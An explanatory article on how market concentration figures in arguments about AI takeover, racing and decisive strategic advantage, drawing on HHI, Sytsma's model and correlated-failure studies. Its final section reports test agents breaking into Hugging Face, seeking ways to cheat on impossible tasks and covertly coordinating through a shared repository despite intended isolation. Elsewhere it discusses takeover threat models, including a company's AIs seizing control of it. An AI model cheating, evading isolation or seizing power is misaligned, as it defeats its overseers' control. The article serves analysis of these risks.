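# Market concentration in arguments about AI takeover and racing

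## What market concentration means and how arguments about AI use it

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. Competition authorities measure it to decide which mergers to challenge, and economists use it, with many caveats, as a rough guide to how far prices exceed costs. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI also depend on it, though they seldom use the term. They consider how many frontier developers there are (companies training models at or near the highest capability reached so far) and how far ahead the leader is. People worry that a company years ahead of the rest, or the AI it has built, could end up in control of everyone else. They also worry that if five companies are level, each will skimp on safety to avoid falling behind.

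Korinek and Vipra (2024) argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* that if AI systems came to do any cognitive work that people can do, the market for those systems would be the entire economy, and whoever dominated it would probably hold unprecedented power. But a firm's share of sales is weak evidence of its power. A firm can make most of the sales in a market without being able to raise its price, or be far ahead technically with hardly any sales.

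### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. Squaring gives the big firms extra weight, so the leader makes 40 percent of the sales but accounts for more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this interpretation to a 1969 paper by Adelman and uses it to compare markets as different as chatbots and gallium.

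Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market harms competition, though the firms may rebut the presumption. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer. The four-firm market above is well over 1,800, and a merger of its two smallest firms would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

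The agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market was 1,800 from 1982. They raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) recounts, returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission under its chairman Andrew Ferguson has kept the 2023 guidelines in effect. A market of five equal firms therefore stopped being classed as highly concentrated in 2010 and was classed that way again in 2023, though the market itself had not changed. The agencies chose these thresholds with harm to customers in mind, and there is no reason to expect a safety race or a seizure of power to begin at the same level of concentration.

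Two very different markets can also get nearly the same score. A market with one firm at 55 percent and 45 firms at 1 percent each scores 3,070, almost the same as the four-firm market. The difference matters to anyone worried about racing, because the four-firm market has four plausible contestants and the other has perhaps one.

### Prices, costs and the threat of entry

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, without losing its customers. A fixed cost is one that stays the same however much the firm sells. For an AI model, training is the main fixed cost and answering one more question is the marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing needed to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for GPT-4o to produce 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads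 and writes), a price thought to be near its cost.

The market power of a given number of firms depends on how they compete. Suppose buyers would take ten units of a product if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price, and each unit costs $1 to make. A monopolist earns the most by charging $5.50. If a second firm sells an identical product and both set prices, either can take every customer from a rival charging $5.50 by charging $5.49, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $1. In this model, called Bertrand competition, two firms are enough to eliminate all market power, and neither earns anything toward its fixed costs.

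In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities instead, for example how much capacity to build, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Each firm holds back a little because extra output lowers the price of everything it already sells. With the same numbers, the price is $4 with two firms, $2.80 with four and $1.90 with nine. The HHI tracks market power in this model. The average margin (price minus marginal cost, as a fraction of price, weighted by market share) equals the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers respond to price. This relationship doesn't hold under Bertrand competition, where two equal firms have an HHI of 5,000 but no market power.

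Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms compete on price, since by many accounts prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But undercutting works only if the cheaper seller can serve all the customers it attracts, so a shortage of chips pushes the market back toward Cournot competition, in which firms compete on quantity. Concentration can also rise for harmless reasons. Akimitsu relays the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a higher concentration index may only mean that efficient firms are winning customers.

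Even a monopolist may lack market power. Baumol built a theory on this possibility in *Contestable Markets* (1982). In a perfectly contestable market, newcomers have the same technology as the incumbent and can leave without losing what they spent. If the only seller charged more than its costs, a newcomer could undercut it, make a profit and leave. The seller keeps its price down to prevent this, so customers pay what they would pay under competition even though the HHI is 10,000.

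No real market is quite like that, including the market for AI. Elon Musk founded the developer xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked third on a leaderboard of users' preferences. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. But Baumol's condition also requires that a firm can leave without losing its investment, and a model nobody wants has little resale value, though the data centers have some. SpaceX now rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so an entrant whose model fails may still recover part of its outlay.

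Entry within seventeen months is quick enough to trouble a monopolist planning its prices over a decade, but too slow to protect against a takeover if a lead of six months would be enough to take control. Entry therefore has to be much faster to count as "easy" in an argument about power than in one about prices.

### Commercial share and capability lead

The lead that matters for those arguments is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead uses the gap, which is the difference between two firms' capability levels. In its model, no firm can advance faster than one unit of capability per unit of time, so a follower advancing at full speed takes time G to cover a gap of G, and the lead equals the gap. Outside the model, the two can differ, because a follower that can copy the leader covers the same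 gap sooner than one that has to rediscover everything.

Market shares are poor evidence of either. Korinek and Vipra estimate that in November 2024, users comparing two answers side by side would have preferred OpenAI's best model to that of Anthropic, then ranked fourth, only about 58 percent of the time. By then, sixteen developers had surpassed OpenAI's original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all other models a year earlier. Yet OpenAI still had the large lead in users and revenue that its earlier technical lead had created.

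The opposite case is more worrying and harder to see. Four firms might each have a quarter of sales while one of them keeps a far stronger model in-house. Sales figures would not show this, because customers choose among released products. Fudenberg and Koh study a version of this case in which new capabilities become visible, and start to earn money, only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

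The commercial value of a lead is a separate question. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs competing for a prize, the extra payoff from finishing ahead. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is how much arriving early counts. At κ = 0, the prize is a lottery and arriving early doesn't help. When κ is very large, the first lab to arrive takes the whole prize. In between, being early helps, but customers can still switch to a later model. Gan's baseline is κ = 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. With that lead over two rivals who are level with each other, a lab's chance of winning rises from a third to 55 percent. Gan chose the baseline to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so it is an illustration, not a measurement of customer loyalty.

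### What to count

All of this takes for granted that we know what one actor is. Often we don't.

Measured concentration differs most between companies and countries. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 for the organizations that released frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares. When models are grouped by the developer's country, the index for 2026 is about 5,500, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, though this figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models through July. Of the 164 models in the 2025 sample, 79 came from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. Calling 164 models from one year "frontier" is a loose use of the word, and there would be considerably fewer developers if only the very best models counted.

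Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms, but they suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The mathematics would be the same, but a country acts as a single player only if its government can direct the companies inside it.

How concentrated AI computing power looks depends on whether one counts the companies that use the chips or the companies that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 five leading developers each used computing power equivalent to between 0.6 million and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. If those five were the whole market, its HHI would be about 2,200. But Epoch AI also estimates that together they probably used under half of the world's AI computing power, in which case they would contribute fewer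 than 560 points to the HHI of the whole market. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google also runs its own frontier developer, invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to developers. Whether Google and Anthropic are two independent actors depends on what Google could make Anthropic do.

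Further up the supply chain, a single company does most or all of the work. Akimitsu gives an index of 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, where the Taiwanese firm TSMC does about 90 percent of the work, and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML isn't counted among AI developers because it sells no AI models, but all of them would eventually be affected if it stopped shipping machines.

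The measured concentration of AI systems depends on whether products are grouped by the company selling them or by the underlying model. At the end of 2023, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce, OpenAI's own products took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's 30 percent and Google's 7 percent. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so grouping by model gives shares of 69 and 7 percent and an HHI of at least 4,810. A customer looking for a better price could still choose between OpenAI and Microsoft, but someone worried about AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, should count them as one, because any dangerous tendency that training had put into the model would have been present in both companies' products.

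How concentrated a market looks depends on what is counted. If five companies each have a fifth of sales, the HHI is 2,000. But all five could license the same model, run it on the chips in one cloud company's data centers, and answer to one government. An argument about pricing should then count five firms, since all five set prices. The relevant number for an argument about racing is one, because only the company that trains the model decides how fast research goes.

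### What four arguments assume

The decisive-advantage argument is about an actor gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world if it chose to. The racing argument is that rivals will enter a race to the bottom, each lowering its safety effort because the others do, to a level none of them prefers. The monopoly-pricing argument is the textbook one about a seller with market power. A multipolar outcome is a world in which several actors hold advanced AI and none dominates, and multipolar risk is the danger of harm from conflict or competition among them.

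These arguments can describe different stages of the same scenario. Korinek and Vipra describe companies racing to become the incumbent, and incumbency is worth racing for mainly if competition later fades. Such an argument assumes that several firms compete now, that few will remain later, and that the leader will keep its lead long enough to profit from it. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the race would disappear, however many labs there were.

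| Argument | Number of actors | Size of the lead | Ease of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | One that matters; the number of followers is secondary | Long enough to turn capability into dominance before anyone catches up | Too slow to matter during the lead |
| Racing | At least two with a real chance of winning | Small enough now for speed to change who wins; lasting enough afterward to be worth winning | Often left out: Gan fixes the number of labs, Fudenberg and Koh use two firms |
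| Monopoly pricing | One seller, or a few that avoid undercutting each other | Large enough that customers see no close substitute | Hard; under Baumol's conditions even a sole seller cannot overcharge |
| Multipolar risk | Several, able to act independently | Too small for any of them to dominate | Not required, but easy entry adds actors |

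## When a lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used *singleton* for a world order in which one agency makes the highest-level decisions and no rival can overrule it. A singleton could be a dictatorship, an elected world government or an AI. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton, but it might choose not to. Countries could also form one by treaty, even if none of them could conquer the rest.

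The argument that an AI developer could get into this position has five steps:

1. One project is ahead of all the others.
2. Its AI speeds up its own AI research.
3. Its lead grows, or at least survives, because it improves faster than rivals can copy it.
4. Its greater AI capability gives it power over rivals, including military power.
5. It uses that power to take control.

The first four steps establish only that the leader could take over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the argument works, but in *Against racing to AGI* they describe how its supporters get from capability to power. In the supporters' account, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work, would automate most labor. Large groups of these systems would speed up technology and economic growth, and the enormous wealth and better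 technology would bring military superiority. All of this assumes that competitors have no AGI of their own.

### What a six-month lead is worth

One developer is nearly always ahead, so the size of the lead matters more than its existence. Suppose one developer is six months behind another on the same exponential path. If capability doubles every D months, the leader's capability is 2^(6/D) times the follower's. That is 1.4 times if doubling takes a year, 4 times if it takes three months, and 64 times if it takes one month.

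If the leader's and follower's capabilities grow with the same constant doubling time, the ratio between them stays the same, however fast they grow. A leader with four times the follower's capability today will still have four times as much next year. The leader can pull ahead in relative terms only if growth accelerates, and the effect on the ratio depends heavily on whose growth accelerates.

If a better chip or a published method reaches both developers on the same day, both speed up together. The ratio between them stays the same, but the lead measured in time shrinks because the follower covers the same gap faster.

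| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's, if the lead stays at six months | Lead in time, if both started six months apart at a 12-month doubling time and sped up together |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

If each developer's speed depends on its own AI instead, the leader accelerates first. Suppose a developer's doubling time halves whenever its capability doubles. Its growth would then become infinitely fast at some date. When the leader is 12 months from that date, a follower six months behind has 18 months to go, and the leader has 1.5 times the follower's capability. The ratio rises to 7 when the leader has one month to go and 27 when it has one week, though the lead is still six months. In practice, a shortage of chips or some other limit would stop this growth at a ratio nobody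 can predict.

One possible measure of a lead is effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, cites estimates, published by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with the research organization Forethought, that better software has recently doubled effective computing power about every six months and that automating AI research might make this progress three to six times as fast. A developer with a six-month lead in software therefore has about twice as much effective computing power as its rival today, and might have 8 to 64 times as much once AI research is automated.

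Even a 64-fold lead is not obviously decisive. The figures in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imply that training GPT-4 took about 67 times as much computation as training GPT-3. Better methods widened the gap further, but nobody could have used GPT-4 to rule a world that had GPT-3. The same ratio might matter much more between systems that can run laboratories and plan military campaigns.

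How much AI already speeds up AI research is uncertain too. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up coding about fourfold on average. An *AI 2027* co-author, adjusting for overoptimistic answers, put the speedup at about twofold. METR, which evaluates AI models, had measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought those figures were too low. Coding is also only part of the work. If it takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, research goes only 1.6 times as fast. Much of the other half may be spent waiting for experiments, which need chips.

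### Local or distributed progress

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could get far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", a phrase quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He thought one AI would improve itself until it was far smarter than anything else, then quickly produce technology that would have taken people decades to develop.

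In this scenario, the market hardly matters. The project needs no customers and no innovations from other firms. Its rivals could not respond within a few weeks, even if there were twenty of them and they were only six months behind.

Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view, many people would improve many technologies over decades or longer, each building on others' work. This assumes a market in which innovations spread through sale, publication or imitation, so that the whole economy accelerates and no single firm outgrows it. In his essay "Total Tech Wars", included in the published collection of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson objected to treating a technological transition as a fight that one side must win outright.

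Their underlying disagreement was about how much of a project's progress comes from inside the project. If nearly all of it does, the leader can accelerate alone, but if nearly all of it comes from outside, everyone accelerates together and the lead shrinks.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, took a position closer to Hanson's but expected much faster change. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would have almost as large an effect on growth and military strength. By the time the best system arrived, the world would already have systems nearly as good.

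Christiano thought an AGI dropped into the world of 2018 would almost certainly gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he expected AGI to arrive in a world that already used weaker AI widely. This assumes that developers build the weaker versions, sell them and let others use them. He found nuclear weapons the most troubling exception to this pattern, because there was no widely used, slightly worse atomic bomb.

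### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's view that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is high for an argument with four steps before the leader makes any decision, because if the steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 74 percent, given the ones before it.

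He began with military history, in which a single warship of a new type could often defeat an entire fleet of the type it replaced. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier, so a 30-year lead over everyone else would have been enough to take over. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed should shrink to between three years and about four months. A six-month lead would be worth 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress (he gives 15 to 150 in his post), so it would be enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

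Kokotajlo offered a simple model of how one project could get that far ahead even if the rest of the world combined always makes more discoveries. Every project can use the innovations that others publish, but only the leader can use the ones it keeps secret. The leader therefore has more to work with than any other project and makes new discoveries slightly faster.

Keeping secrets is hard, but he expected spying and leaks to increase only a little while research sped up enormously, since spies and employees would still be people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. This comparison works better for ideas than for AI models, because a trained model is a file, and a rival that stole it would have the leader's current capability as soon as it could run the file.

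The leader must also be able to afford to keep its best work secret, since rivals that sell theirs can spend the income on chips. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years, and pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit. This secrecy is therefore easiest for a developer with a rich backer, whatever its market share.

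He withdrew the argument in 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. A leading project might take 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, which is like 90 percent of the acceleration coming from a wind that blows on both cars. The distance then grows a little, while the lead in time shrinks dramatically, much as in the last column of the table above. Keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

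He did not give up on the conclusion entirely. He thought a single corporation making 30 percent of the strategically relevant research progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. This guess is one of the few places where the argument deals directly with market concentration. If five developers were equal, none would reach that share. Three equal developers would all exceed it, but they couldn't all dominate one another, so a large share can't be enough without a lead as well.

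Followers might also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo expected that to be difficult, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project, which might gain the advantage itself.

### One company in front

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The authors invented the company to avoid singling out a real one, but having a single leader also shapes the plot, because a few people at one company make the most important decisions. At a doubling time of one month, a three-month lead is a factor of 8 and a nine-month lead is a factor of 512, so the size of OpenBrain's advantage varies greatly within the stated range.

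Actual developers have often been closer together, as Korinek and Vipra's figures for late 2024 suggest. Researchers who change employers also take ideas with them. The scenario predicted that gaps would widen later, once each company's best internal models were doing much of its research.

A lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage if the leader stopped releasing its models. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that companies would release few new models during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding up AI progress further. Rivals then couldn't use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

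The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates and speeds several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Later in 2026, the project estimated that real progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. It also lowered its odds of a very fast takeoff, because a developer that discovers a better method has to train a model again to benefit from it. A slower takeoff makes a lead of any given length worth less, since capability doubles fewer times while the lead lasts.

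They also judged the leading companies' security to be worse than the scenario had assumed, though perhaps not their protection of the model files. Poor security makes it easier for rivals to catch up by stealing from them. None of these changes replaced the single leader with several evenly matched companies. But in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a piece by Steven Veld on what happens when superhuman AIs compete for control, a question that hardly arises with only one such AI.

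### From capability to power

A company with the best AI in the world still operates inside a country with police, courts and an army. Christiano found it plausible that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he was much more doubtful about corporations. Kokotajlo replied, in the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that he imagined a company gaining control of the United States government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than fighting it, usually after the company's own AIs had taken over the company. If so, a lab's chances depend mainly on how well officials, courts and voters can resist it, and little on the size of its lead over other labs.

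Rivals with worse AI can still deter a country that leads in AI if enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the fear that a superintelligence could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defense that stops every missile. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this, and that others think espionage would soon erase any advantage.

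Construction also takes time. Sytsma gives a range of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center. A six-month lead is too short to build either, unless AI speeds up construction enormously. To gain a decisive advantage in six months, the leader would have to use something quicker, such as cyberattacks, persuasion or weapons that existing factories can produce. The argument that a lead would be decisive is much stronger for a lead of several years, but a lead that long is also much harder to keep.

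A project might have a decisive strategic advantage without realizing it, or attack because it wrongly believes it has one. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries also have an incentive to start a war to prevent an adversary from getting AGI if they believe it would let its owner dominate them.

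A project could use the advantage without taking over. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with well-behaved AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. But if nobody could break the ban, the body enforcing it would be close to a singleton.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson argued in "Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?" (Forethought, 2025) that a leader might not need to conquer anyone if its economy kept growing faster than everyone else's. According to Sytsma, Davidson emphasized that faster growth could make a country strategically dominant in practice through economic size alone.

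Sytsma's own study formalizes a similar idea. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself, so that incomes diverge and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. When investment responds slowly, the model also tracks the gap in ordinary capital.

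The core of the model fits in two equations. Let x be the gap in AI quality and z the gap in deployment, both in logarithms, so that zero means parity. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, and if hardware is plentiful:

change in x per year = −a·x + β·z

change in z per year = ρ·x − b·z

Here a and b measure how quickly each gap closes by itself, as the follower imitates the leader or the leader's market fills up. β measures how strongly wider use improves AI, for example through the data it generates, and ρ measures how strongly better AI increases use. If a is positive, the lead fades when β × ρ is less than a × b and grows when β × ρ is greater. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so β × ρ is 0.81, far above the 0.04 for a × b, and the gap between the economies widens.

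He calls this loop a development flywheel. Another loop appears when hardware is scarce. The richer economy buys more chips, the chips allow more deployment, deployment improves its AI, and better AI makes it richer still. A chip shortage can therefore entrench the leader, although it slows both sides. The third possibility is an intelligence explosion, in which a is negative, so a gap in AI quality widens by itself.

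Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. About 21 percent of the runs converged, meaning that the lead tended to fade, and 79 percent diverged. In 51 percent of all runs, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income, which would take a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year for 20 years. In the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

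A longer head start made the eventual gap bigger but hardly affected whether the gap widened. The share of runs that converged stayed between 20 and 24 percent across all head starts. With fast investment, the share reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a two-year one. Whether an open gap tends to close matters most in this model, and it can't be judged from the leader's head start alone.

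Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. It is true that one isn't necessary, but the importance of this is easy to overstate, because 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap included an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82, the hardware loop accounted for 80 and the flywheel alone for 2.

The headline percentages also depend heavily on what he chose to sample. He drew the growth rate of the technology gap evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so five draws in eight assumed one from the start. Nearly four-fifths of these roughly 2,500 runs reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion, about 5 percent reached that gap and more than half converged. The 79 percent is not an estimate of how likely divergence is,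 because it would be lower if fewer of the draws had assumed an intelligence explosion.

The upper end of that range, 0.50, depends on market structure. Sytsma got it by supposing that only the leader had automated its AI research, and that a quarter of the resulting speedup remained as a lasting gap after imitation. If the follower automated its research a few months later, the case for a number that high would mostly disappear. Sytsma also assumes that the strength of imitation stays the same however large the gap becomes. He notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

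Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average in the runs that produced one. That would leave a follower time to respond, though most responses in the model came too late. Sytsma tested a package of measures to restrict the leader's technology and hardware, starting once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12 percent of cases with one.

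Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and war, and it assumes that AI always does what its operators intend. It also assumes competitive markets within each economy, so no firm has market power and the results don't carry over directly to a contest between companies. Two American labs can rent chips from the same cloud provider, raise money from the same investors and hire each other's researchers. A gap between them should therefore close faster than a gap between two hostile blocs, unless one lab can keep its best models and methods to itself.

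## Takeover and loss of control with one developer and with many

If one developer has a decisive strategic advantage, nothing its rivals have built could stop its AI from taking control. When several developers have similarly capable AI, the chance of an AI takeover also depends on how many of their systems would try and whether the rest could stop them.

### One bad system or all of them

Call a developer's AI bad if it would take control from people given the chance, and let p be the probability of that. Suppose there are N developers, whose AIs turn out good or bad independently of one another. If one bad system is enough for a takeover, people are safe only when all N systems are good:

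risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If any good system could stop the bad ones, a takeover requires every system to be bad:

risk = p^N

Suppose each developer's system has an independent 10 percent chance of being bad. With one developer, the risk is 10 percent. With five, it rises to about 41 percent if one bad system is enough, but falls to 0.001 percent if all five must be bad.

The truth could easily lie in between. If a takeover needs at least two bad systems out of five, the risk is 8.1 percent, slightly less than with a single developer. If it needs at least three, the risk is 0.9 percent. But with a threshold of two, five developers become more dangerous than one once p is above about 13 percent. With a threshold of three, five developers are safer as long as p is below 50 percent.

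The number of bad AI systems needed to succeed depends on what they are trying to do. An AI trying to release an engineered virus might need no help, and good AIs elsewhere could not undo the release. An AI trying to take power would have to defeat the other AIs or win them over. Takeover is therefore more likely than destruction to require several bad systems. The two cases overlap, though, because an AI able to cause a catastrophe could also threaten one to get its way.

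Both formulas also keep p fixed as N changes, although developers under competitive pressure might cut safety work and so raise it.

### Correlated failure

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers use similar training methods on much the same text, hire each other's researchers and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so a flaw in one AI may well turn up in the others. Suppose that with probability r all five systems have the same outcome, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. Then r is also the correlation between any two of them.

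| Correlation r | One bad system is enough | Takeover needs two | Takeover needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 8.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.1 raises the risk a thousandfold if a takeover needs all five systems to be bad, but hardly changes it if one is enough. When all of them are needed, adding developers can't bring the risk below r × p, the correlation times the chance that a given system is bad. Anyone who relies on good AIs to stop bad ones therefore has to believe that the AIs would very rarely all go bad together.

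Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, but nobody has measured how often different developers' AIs would all try to take control. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among each question's three wrong answers. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points, after adjusting for accuracy, so the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of independent systems. More accurate models also had more errors in common, which suggests that the overlap may grow as models improve.

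Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answers. It also estimated how similar 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, since two texts with shared patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for failing together and the least similar 0.086. Real differences between models may therefore halve the rate of joint failure above chance, but they don't reduce it to zero.

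Correlations among AI forecasts are much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by models from Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If AIs' willingness to take over were equally correlated, having five developers instead of one would reduce the risk only from 10 to 7.7 percent, even if a takeover required all five systems to be willing.

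AIs from different developers can share a false belief because they learned from the same text. They can still pursue different goals, since each developer shapes its model's behavior in its own later training. But if rewarding AIs for success on tasks tends to make them seek power, every developer that trains them this way faces the same danger.

### Would rival AIs check one another?

An AI planning a takeover would have to act among many other AIs, some about as capable as itself. Their owners would have strong reasons to use them to look for break-ins, inspect its code and warn the authorities. A rival developer would also gain customers by exposing it. Even another AI planning a takeover might interfere, because the first one's success would end its own chances.

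One developer's AI has already helped against another's, in a small way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with American frontier models, the models' guardrails got in the way. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A customer with only one supplier would have had no other model to use. Still, analyzing an attack is much easier than stopping one.

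A checker works badly when it shares the weaknesses of the AI it checks. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked stronger models down for correct answers that differed from its own.

More checkers don't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given. People relying on AIs to expose each other would have the same trouble if one AI raised an alarm and fourteen said that everything was fine.

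#### Cooperation between AIs

The AIs might also prefer to work together. The July attack is the best evidence so far that agents can organize themselves on a large scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave messages in a shared software repository, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board.

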